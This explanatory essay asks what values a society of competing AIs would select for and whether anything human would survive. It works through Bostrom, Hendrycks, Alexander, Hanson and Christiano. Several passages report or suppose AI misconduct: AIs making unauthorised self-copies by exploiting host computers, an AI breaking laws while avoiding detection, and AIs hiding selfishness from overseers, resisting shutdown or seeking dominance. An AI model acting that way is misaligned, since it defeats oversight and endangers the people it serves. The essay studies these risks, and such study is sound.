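# What a society of competing AIs would value, and whether it would preserve anything human

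## What might survive among competing AIs

A society of competing AIs is a possible future in which many artificial minds of comparable power trade, bargain and fight over resources, and none can overpower all the others combined. In the more familiar story, one machine takes control of everything, and the outcome depends mostly on the goals its makers gave it. With many machines, the outcome also depends on which of them prosper and what they pass on to their successors. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers therefore ask what such minds would end up wanting, and whether anything human would last among them.

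Suppose some decades from now AI systems run most firms. They belong to lineages, whose members inherit their design and training from earlier systems and so behave alike. One lineage makes chips, another operates power stations, and a third insures them both and settles their customers' disputes. Each pays for electricity and computing time from its earnings. A system with a surplus rents more hardware and starts more copies of itself, while a system that runs at a loss can't pay for its hardware, and its copies stop. Humans may own shares in these firms, live on a pension the firms pay, or be gone.

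Few people claim to know what would survive among competing AIs. In July 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud convened a workshop on the long-run consequences of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests still count.

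### Human beings, human values and human-like values

Three different things could last in an AI society, and an argument that one would last is easily mistaken for an argument that another would. Human beings could last, with bodies, homes and descendants. Human values could last if AIs kept acting for the sake of what people care about, such as friendship or the relief of suffering, whether or not any people remained. AIs could also have values that merely resemble ours, such as cooperation or curiosity, and that they would have even if they had learned nothing from us.

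People, concern for what they cared about, and human-like cooperation could each survive without the others. A lineage of AIs interested in primates might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, much as a laboratory keeps a cell line, without caring whether they were happy. AIs that had learned to care about what people cared about might carry on after the last human had died. Two trading AIs might honour every contract between them because a known cheat finds no partners, yet clear a human town for a solar farm because its people had nothing to trade. Showing that cooperation benefits AIs gives a reason to expect human-like values among them, but leaves open whether they would cooperate with people.

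The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who spoke at Duvenaud's workshop on whether goodness can compete, thinks that humans cannot compete as workers once the technology is mature, because machines will do almost any job more efficiently. But he distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. His example is a security guard whom parents hire to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, and the parents' care for their children directs it. The children, who neither work nor give orders, are the thing valued.

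At present, one person often does the work, on his own behalf and for his own welfare. AI could separate these roles. Carlsmith considers a scenario in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, and fights if necessary, as well as any rival, then gives the proceeds to its owner to spend on things with no competitive use. He calls this scenario strange and open to question in many ways, but it does establish the limited point that human values could survive competition even after human labour was no longer competitive.

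The guard example also shows what could go wrong. The parents could run out of money to pay him, or he could stop doing what they hired him for. Because protection costs money, a rival household with no children and no guard has more left for everything else.

### Wanting something for its own sake

A guard who protects the children only for his wages places instrumental value on their safety, because he wants it as a means to something else. A guard who has grown fond of them places terminal value on it, because he wants it for its own sake. The two guards seem the same on an ordinary night, but they act differently when the wages stop or someone offers them more to look the other way.

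In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers the machine version, using "final" for what others call terminal. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate more decimals of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more decimals. Once it expected to get more by destroying the human species, it would immediately change its behavior. Bostrom concludes that relying on instrumental values for safety is dangerous. He has in mind a machine that might gain extreme power. In an AI society, rivals could punish an AI that turned on humans, but only if they had their own reasons to.

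Agents can also change which of their values are instrumental and which are final. Bostrom observes that a person who decides to have a child may not yet value the child for its own sake but may expect to later. Machines might make a similar change for commercial reasons. An agent that nobody trusts misses good deals, so it has an instrumental reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and to let others inspect its workings to confirm that it has done so. An agent also has a reason to delete any part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and processing but will hardly ever affect a decision. A population of AIs that could edit themselves might therefore gain and lose final values even if competition eliminated none of them.

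Bostrom argues that we can't count on very intelligent machines coming to care about the right things on their own. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a machine could use just as well to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as to advance medicine. He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

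Bostrom argues that a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any suffering that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging his life around this preference, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only that skill.

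The reply defends the thesis by limiting it to a claim about which minds are possible, leaving open which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values, but he wrote that in 2012, before anyone had trained large language models on vast amounts of human writing. The goals of real AIs depend on who makes them, what they learn from, and which of them multiply.

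Bostrom would not be surprised if an alien that had evolved elsewhere cared about food, injury and offspring, and, if its species was social, about loyalty to its group and punishing free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, because it has no ancestors that competed with one another. After enough generations in a society of competing AIs, however, an artificial mind would have such ancestors.

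### Selection

Selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more copies become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of its conditions in 1970: individuals must vary, the variation must pass at least partly from parents to offspring, and the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce. As *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes, some theorists dispute how general this list is, mostly over how random drift fits into it, but it remains the generally accepted summary.

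Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but not genes or bodies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet these conditions. AIs vary in their algorithms, data and computing power. They inherit traits because developers adapt new versions from old ones and because AIs can learn from one another and transfer what they have stored. They differ in fitness because the more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving ones are more likely to replace their rivals. Hendrycks grants that many harmless things also evolve in this sense, including car designs and political parties, but car designs are not agents and political parties can't exist without people.

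A small model shows what selection adds up. In the version that Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use, each member of a lineage takes action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. The environment is the same for everyone. With probability *p* it suits *a*, and then those who chose *a* leave *m* offspring each and the others leave none; the rest of the time it suits *b*, and the reverse happens. The lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

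log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*.

Suppose *a* is the right choice seven times in ten. An individual has the best chance of surviving the next round if it chooses *a*. But a lineage whose members all choose *a* dies out the first time *b* is right. The most successful lineage has 70% of its members choose *a* and 30% choose *b*, so it loses some of them in every generation. A lineage in which 90% choose *a* grows more slowly. By the formula, it falls behind by about 14% a generation, and after ten generations it would typically be about a fifth the size of the most successful lineage. The model favours whatever makes a lineage multiply, and its members' preferences matter only through what they do. Selection would neither favour nor disfavour a value that never changed an agent's behaviour and used no resources.

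Lo and Zhao also compare three ways in which a population can adapt. If behaviour is fixed at birth, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation is faster. If they also make several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, it is faster still, provided learning works well enough. Genetically, animals are largely confined to the first way. A trained AI can be copied with everything it has learned, so its lineage could use all three. But if an agent tests its variants against the wrong target, more searching gets it to that wrong target sooner. Growth and failure in the outside world can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Value drift, a change in what agents want from one generation to the next that nobody chose, could therefore be quick among AIs even without pressure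 from competitors.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this applies to AI now. In an article that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announced in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguished "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find this distinction especially useful, but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is domesticated rather than feral, and that the article overstates how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

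Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that a breeder can judge a complicated system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare and catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that these abilities did not come from evolution. Selection needs more than self-copying, because the copies would also have to differ in inherited ways that made some spread faster than others, outside human control. For now, Boudry seems to have the stronger argument. An AI society that ran its own firms and started its own copies would be the ecosystem case.

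### One ruler or many

The alternative to a society of competing AIs is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

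A singleton, like an AI society, may contain an enormous number of agents with aims of their own, but it also has the power to change the terms on which they compete. If it disliked where selection was leading, it could tax one kind of lineage, forbid another and subsidise a third, which Bostrom describes as reshaping the fitness function. No member of an AI society could do this alone, though many of them might agree to do it together. The danger of a singleton is that, if it is bad, it has no neighbours to overtake it or to take in those who flee.

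Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms to states, and he allowed that a singleton might form peacefully if all advanced cultures converged on the same values. A society of competing AIs may therefore be temporary, but its competition would still help determine what the eventual singleton valued.

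Several laboratories now deploy models of similar strength, so a world of many AIs is a real possibility in 2026. These laboratories can also run very large numbers of agents. Lo and Zhao relay OpenAI's claim that roughly 10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem at the same time in September and shared what they found.

Those 10,000 agents are closer to one worker than to a society, since one company had set them all to one task. Software agents that can duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills are hard to count by body or personality, and Bostrom suggests that their final values might be a better guide. By that count, ten thousand copies with one goal are one party. An AI society needs several lineages that want different things, or at least want the same resources for different owners.

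### How something human might last

One way a trait could survive among competing AIs is by helping the lineages that have it outgrow those that lack it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition among machines would reward cooperation much as it did among our ancestors. This would mainly preserve human-like values, though it could also preserve human values where the two coincide. It would do little for people who have nothing to offer the AIs.

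Something human might also survive because it is useful to AIs. They might want living humans as trading partners, as a source of knowledge, or for some purpose no one has thought of. People would be safe for as long as they were useful, though perhaps only as many of them as the AIs needed.

Something human might also survive because people build it in and something protects it from change. Makers might train human values into the first AIs, or laws might reserve land and income for people, and later generations of machines might leave these alone. An agent has a reason to guard its terminal values, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Protection is the only one of these routes open to things that neither help an AI compete nor serve any of its other ends. Those things may include much of what people care about most. Protection also takes resources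 that an AI could use to compete, and its rivals may include power-maximisers, agents that want growth and resources for their own sake and have nothing else to protect.

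## The argument that competition removes every value that does not pay

Two lineages of AIs start with the same income. One spends part of it on music, friendship and supporting a few million humans. The other spends everything on hardware and new copies of itself, so it grows faster. After enough time it holds nearly all the wealth, and almost none of the world's income is spent on music or humans.

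In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) set out an early version of this argument against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has already produced minds, language and science. He thinks that record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it began, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long run of progress. Even a reliable trend could stop. Bostrom concludes that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution won't take a direction that is bad for us, though he does not claim that it will.

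### Work without play, and work with nobody there

People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing and food for their own sake. In the environment where these tastes evolved, ancestors who had them left more descendants than those who didn't. In a different environment, Bostrom suggests, the fittest agents might do nothing but repetitive work, forever improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They might be conscious and still have very little to live for. The agents who would lose out, which he calls "eudaemonic" (from the Greek for flourishing), are conscious and keep spending time and money on what they enjoy.

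Humans have escaped this so far because our desires lag behind our circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and children to bring up, and hardly any evolved desire is for descendants as such. If technology stood still for long enough, our desires would probably adapt through genes or culture. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

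People also reproduce slowly. A child takes about fifteen years to mature, whereas a copied program is mature at once, and a population of digital minds might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so income per mind would fall until most minds could hardly afford to copy themselves. A government that promised every mind a minimum income and let them all copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

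In Bostrom's other scenario, competition eliminates the workers themselves as well as fun. People first upload their minds by scanning their brains in enough detail to run them on computers. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that used to do its own accounts rents an arithmetic module because that is cheaper. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module to manage its affairs according to its goals. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves become less competitive. The economy may end up full of clever modules but contain no one who is conscious, even though nobody intended this outcome, because each replacement made economic sense.

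This scenario assumes that minds can be divided into standard modules, which Bostrom concedes might not be true. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also assumes that a system can plan and bargain as well as humans do without being conscious. If it can't, outsourcing those tasks would move consciousness to other systems without ending it.

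### Why display and play could lose their use

Dancing, poetry and parties have lasted since the Stone Age, even though they look like a waste of effort. One explanation is that they work as signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, so a peahen can trust it as a sign of health. Perhaps advanced minds would keep music, or even consciousness, to prove their quality to one another.

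Bostrom doubts that showy displays would survive among competing AIs. Much display in nature serves courtship, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. They may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank checks whether a customer is rich by asking for statements, not by looking at his watch. Similarly, a digital mind could let an auditor inspect it directly. Even the displays that did survive might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their wealth in public.

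The point about auditing matters most for AIs, because an auditor can at least open their files, though it may not be possible to read an AI's motives reliably from them. If auditing stayed unreliable, signals that take a lot of resources to send would still be somewhat useful.

### Changing what pays

One remedy would be to prevent agents that do nothing but multiply from arising. Copying errors are a small problem, since an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. But learning, new abilities and new combinations of modules could also change an agent's character, and only a society that stopped changing could rule them all out. Besides, some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

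Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that firms outsourced only the tasks where the gain was greatest. He would leave most other agents alone. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might even help, if they added more to the world's wealth than they took.

Bostrom argues that a policy might be needed even though people who value eudaemonic minds could pay for them. The more productive agents might steal from the others or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their tastes or fail to pass them on. Free-riding is also a problem, because a million people may all want such minds to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution will make no noticeable difference and so spends the money on something else.

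The policy would have to be global. If one country taxed its most productive agents and another didn't, the first would fall behind, and selection would start again between countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He also considers a world without one, in which war breaks out among agents that can bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms, and their partners could never desert them. But that route would be destructive and dangerous, and the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

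### Losing what everyone still wants

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found the same process in ordinary life. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", situations in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead and end up no further ahead than before. Alexander names these situations after Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, borrowing the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

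One of Alexander's examples is pure selection. Rats on a fertile island spend their spare time making art until the island fills up. A sect gives up art to search for food, fewer of its members starve, and after some generations no rat makes art. But in most of his examples nobody dies out. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. A clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more but can't, because his rivals would undercut him. The parents still want time with their children, and the manufacturer still wishes his workers well. Alexander's main addition to Bostrom is that competition can remove a value from people's behaviour even though they all still hold it.

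Alexander also asks why things are not already much worse. One reason is that we currently have spare resources. Another is that bodies have limits, so even a slave owner gains nothing by starving his slaves. Firms must also please customers and attract workers, and people can make agreements and enforce them. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these restraints. Minds that copy themselves would use up the spare resources, and machines don't have bodily limits such as the need for sleep. A coffee plantation has reason to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but it loses that reason once a robot picks coffee more cheaply, and pickers without wages can't protect themselves as customers. In an AI society, firms would have reason to treat people well only while those people had something to sell or money to spend.

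Agreements might work better against some traps than others. If every parent wants more time at home, every parent gains from an enforceable ban on second jobs. A power-maximiser gains nothing from a ban on abandoning art, because it never wanted art, so others would have to compensate it or force it to comply. Alexander ultimately hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and governs everything, rather than relying on agreements. Such a superintelligence would be one form of Bostrom's singleton.

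Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and argues that niceness could survive if behaviour were only 95% selfish. That may well be right about parents and manufacturers, who can shame a cheat or keep a promise at some loss to themselves. The argument is weaker when applied to selection, because agents that are 95% selfish may have to compete with agents that are 100% selfish.

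### What one percentage point does

A lineage that spends on its values grows by 9% a cycle. Its rival spends on nothing but growth and manages 10%. The spending lineage starts with 99 times as much. After *t* cycles, the ratio of its resources to its rival's is

99 × (1.09 / 1.10)^*t*.

The two are equal when this ratio is 1, which gives

*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.09) ≈ 4.595 / 0.00913 ≈ 503.

The rival therefore overtakes the spending lineage after about 503 cycles, and after another 503 the rival has the 99-to-1 lead. A bigger head start makes little difference. If the spending lineage began with 999 times as much as the rival, it would stay in front for about 756 cycles. Reducing the growth it gives up for its values helps far more. If it gave up only a tenth of a percentage point, growing by 9.9% per cycle, it would keep its lead for about 5,050 cycles.

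How long that is depends on how fast the agents multiply. At 10% a cycle, a lineage doubles in a little over seven cycles. A rival that doubled every week would take the lead within sixteen months, while one that doubled every twenty years would need nearly 1,400 years.

In this example, the spending lineage still grows by a factor of about seven billion billion before its rival catches up. Bostrom distinguishes between agents that run out of resources and agents whose share of a growing total shrinks. He considers even the shrinking share a disaster, because the rival uses up space, matter and sunlight that could have gone to something better. No lineage could grow like this for long in a finite world, and once the total stopped growing, a smaller share would mean a smaller amount. If the ratio between the two growth factors stayed the same, the spending lineage would have about one ten-thousandth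 of everything after 1,500 cycles.

The rival wins only if both lineages pass on their values. If 0.5% of the rival's members came to share the spending lineage's values in each cycle, and nobody went the other way, the spending lineage would settle at about 55% of the total. If more than about 0.9% changed sides, the rival would dwindle. Something similar happens among people. Alexander describes the Quiverfull movement, whose members have very large families hoping to outnumber everyone else, and cites an article from the movement which concedes that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. Machines might pass on their values more reliably, because a verified copy starts with the original's values, although it may learn different ones later.

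The argument also holds only if pursuing these values keeps using resources that could have gone to growth. A lineage could delay this until no rival threatened it, or pursuing its values might bring in as many resources as it used. In either case, the lineage would no longer grow more slowly than its rivals.

The argument also requires that nobody intervene. A levy of about 0.9% of the rival's holdings each cycle would reduce its growth to 9% and keep the shares from changing further. The levy is small, but someone would have to be strong enough to collect it from every lineage that preferred not to pay.

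### Competitors that begin as people

Bostrom's modules and power-maximisers might have almost nothing in common with us. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, considers minds that start out just like ours. He supposes that the first cheap machines as capable as people will be emulations of particular human brains, or "ems", and uses standard economics and social science to work out how they would live.

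Ems (brain emulations) would live much as Bostrom's argument predicts. Since anyone could copy a good worker, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. Hanson says in *Q&A with Robin Hanson* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and that many would do a few hours' work and then end or retire. All humans would have to stop working, though he expects them to be rich as a group and to have most of the Earth to themselves "at least for a while".

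Yet Hanson expects much of human nature to last. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, his ems have friendships, love affairs, rituals and quarrels. They still want lasting partners and pleasant company in what leisure they have, and many are religious. He also thinks their society would be more conformist and communal than ours, because most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or old colleagues from other families of copies.

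Hanson and Bostrom assume the same kind of competition, but Hanson's ems mostly reproduce as exact copies. An exact copy of a brilliant engineer has her affections as well as her skill, and a firm that can't separate them must take both. Alexander fears that ems could edit themselves, and that those which removed their desire for art or love would outcompete those which kept it. Hanson's list of surviving traits is therefore most believable for the period before anyone can edit a mind.

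Selection could have much of the same effect even without editing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expects people to choose robot-like humans for emulation, and calls talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly". Choosing a few hundred people out of some eight billion leaves enormous room to select for temperament. Caplan does not think human nature changes easily, and in another Econlib post he finds it largely constant from ancient Rome through Shakespeare to the present. But a few hundred people have never before supplied almost the whole workforce. *The Age of Em*, however, describes whole teams being copied together, and an employer choosing a team might prefer people who like one another to people who resemble robots.

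### Wolves, dogs and feral machines

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Hendrycks, argues that selection would favour AIs that act selfishly towards us, which is a nearer danger than the loss of art or consciousness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A liver fluke that steers an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it, is selfish in this sense.

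Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies could make selection the main influence on what AIs become. He imagines one firm that tells its AI never to break the law, and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would help, so it generally does better. Its owners give it more to do. After months without a mistake they stop checking its work, and eventually AIs design the next AIs. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less scrupulous systems would outcompete them.

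Humans are often kind to relatives and to people who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that either motive would protect us from AIs that were not our kin and could do everything better than we can. He proposes shaping AIs' motives, limiting what they may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Dogs meet these conditions too, but selection made most of them friendly because breeders, for generations, killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using Lewontin's broad definition of selection to show that AIs evolve, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no one chooses what reproduces.

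Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Animals inherit mainly from their parents and change in small steps. AI developers copy ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so lines of descent are tangled and selection has less effect. The most important dimension here is how far intelligent agents direct the process. In biology, a species counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, Boudry and Friederich count the AIs of their time as domesticated, since people decided which systems to build and release.

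Domesticated AIs would not necessarily be safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that some breeders want vicious dogs, and that an army could breed AIs to be lethal. Breeders also can't select against a trait they can't see, and an AI that understood how humans were choosing might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This works as a reply to Hendrycks's account of its origin, but it offers little reassurance if selfishness arises in some other way, and they leave those dangers open.

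Competition could still push companies to breed something that none of them wanted. Boudry (2025) answers that customers do much of the selecting. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Even hostile governments, he argues, want obedient weapons. The comparison with airlines has limits, some of which he and Friederich discuss. Engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand neural networks, and an aircraft can go wrong in fewer ways than a general-purpose AI. Customers can also reward the wrong things. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* points to a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou on misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences.

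Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AIs to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time over many generations. They disagree with him about whether ordinary commercial competition leads to that situation. Boudry reports that reading Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich came to worry less about evolution but continued to worry about other kinds of disaster.

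An AI society that controlled its own copying would be feral by this definition. Boudry and Friederich also argue that blind selection would be unlikely to govern such a society, because very intelligent machines would plan their own development rather than rely on clumsy trial and error. That may be true of each lineage separately, but a lineage that designs its successors to love music still has to compete with one that designs its successors only to grow, and no one is choosing between the two. Foresight might even speed up the loss of such values. Bostrom notes that agents who expect their pleasures to make them lose the competition may cut back on them long before any rival overtakes them.

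## Whether an agent can compete without giving up its values

A lineage that pays for music while its rival is still growing eventually loses its lead, but it could delay the music until there was nothing left to compete for. If it spent all its income on hardware and new copies for as long as its rival did, both would grow by 10% a cycle, and a 99-to-1 lead would stay the same.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AIs to pursue the goals people intend, made a general version of this claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching strategy to gain about as much influence. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so this influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it. If the assumption holds,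 agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian who competes against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources by whatever means work best, including war if necessary. An observer couldn't tell them apart until the end, when the machine turns its resources into paperclips and the utilitarian uses hers to create happy lives.

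Suppose that AIs with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources, and humans, helped by AIs that do what humans want, control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the alien AIs have and each able to compete as well as they do. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the alien AIs, so humans should expect to keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. He adds that a real majority could do better, because it could stop the minority from doing something bad.

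The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof is about which strategies are available, and it doesn't require either player to imitate the other. A gunfighter who waits for his opponent to draw and then copies him will die, although he could have drawn first. The assumption can therefore hold even if a majority loses everything because it noticed a threat too late.

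### What can wait and what can't

An agent that waits to act on its values might lose very little ground. For example, two civilisations might send out probes that settle one star after another and build more probes at each. One civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. Every probe has to carry an enormous store of maps and engineering knowledge. Adding an instruction to build happy lives at the end might increase that store by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the difference luck would make.

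Even a handicap this small would be decisive if the competition went on forever. But the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies out of reach, so the competition will end. The figures are guesses, but they show why an agent may lose almost nothing by keeping a value it can postpone acting on.

Some values can't be postponed, because people want to eat, rest and see their friends this year. Christiano considers a case in which AIs with 1% of the world's resources spend everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AIs' share of long-run influence would rise from 1% to about 9%. If people set their tenth aside once and left it to grow, humans' loss of influence would stop there, and a majority might recover it by taxing savers. The loss would compound if people kept drawing on the tenth every year.

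Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers a failure of alignment the most important. If every clever AI turned out to want paperclips, building a clever AI would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Carlsmith is more interested in what could go wrong after people had solved that problem. He gave a shorter version of his talk at the July 2025 workshop, and an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), record two kinds of competitive disadvantage. One is the extra time and money it takes to develop an AI that pursues the right values. The other comes from the values themselves, as when an honest firm loses a contract to a firm that lies.

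### Successors that want the same things

A lineage that waits has to pass its values on, perhaps thousands of times, to successors much cleverer than the AIs that designed them. How well AIs can do this determines whether competition keeps changing what they want. There are three main possibilities.

A single AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. It would need a large lead and would have to know how to rebuild its own mind without changing its goals. It would then be a singleton, and its original goals would determine the future.

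Improvement might instead be spread across a whole economy of AIs, each designing its own successors and handing over to them. Suppose they could all pass on their values exactly, without using up resources to do so. Competition would then stop changing values, because every lineage could compete as hard as any other and still keep its own. If AIs that cared about people held 60% of the world's resources when exact copying became possible, they could expect to keep about 60%. This scenario requires copying to be equally easy for every set of values and the agents to be patient enough to postpone what they want.

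In the remaining scenario, competition continues to shape values indefinitely. This requires much less, since it is enough that some agents' values let them produce successors with fewer resources than others need.

One reason to expect such a difference is that testing a successor's values takes time. Suppose engineers discover a kind of mind that works twice as fast. A lineage that cares what its successors want will test the new design before giving it power, while a lineage that is happy for any successor to have power can switch immediately. If testing slowed the careful lineage's growth even slightly, that lineage would eventually lose any lead it had.

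The careless lineage also loses something, since its descendants may want things it never wanted. It expands faster than a lineage that insists on close copies, but fewer of its descendants are like it. Selection would therefore favour an intermediate degree of faithfulness. Carelessness should do best where there are new territories or designs to exploit, and faithfulness where everything already has an owner. Many European colonies later broke away, but they spread their founders' languages and laws much further than a country that stayed at home could have.

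Machines can easily copy themselves exactly, but a lineage that only copied itself would never improve. Building a better mind with the same goals is harder, because no one can yet find the goals in one neural network and move them to another. Exact delegation is therefore most plausible late in the history of an AI society, when few better designs are left to find. By then, selection would have had a long time to act on the agents' values.

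Even if competition never stopped, the starting point could matter. Most of an AI's environment would consist of other AIs, and a population can settle into many stable patterns depending on how it began. Humans still have traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Competition can waste resources without favouring one set of values over another. Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse this problem with good values being a handicap, and he says Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't separate the two well enough.

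An arms race is an example of pure waste. Suppose a benevolent lineage and a lineage that makes paperclips each choose between a small arsenal and a large one. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the benevolent lineage gets, and the second is what the paperclip maker gets.

| | Paperclip maker: small arsenal | Paperclip maker: large arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent lineage: small arsenal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
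| **Benevolent lineage: large arsenal** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its rival does, each lineage's payoff is higher by one if it chooses a large arsenal. So both arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither armed. They want completely different things, but neither wants missiles for their own sake, so both would sign a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such promises easier to trust. Schaeffer's notes on the shorter talk describe the chance of success as "Not at all clear."

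Carlsmith's other example is a race to settle space, which he takes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In Hanson's model, colonists land at a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so each one belongs to whoever gets there first. A colony's expected number of daughter colonies, if every target star is still empty, is

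*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launcher, *C* is the cost of one more seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony that stays longer has more resources and can launch more seeds, but its descendants reach the next stars later.

Suppose one in ten seeds survives. A patient colony might wait until it could launch a thousand seeds and have a hundred daughters, while a hasty colony might launch as soon as it had ten seeds and have only one daughter. The hasty colony's descendants would reach the empty stars first and form the frontier. Hanson shows that *G* must equal 1 at the very front. If colonists there could still increase in number, some of them could trade a little of that increase for more speed and pull ahead. Colonies at the front therefore grow enormously and lose almost everything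 they launch.

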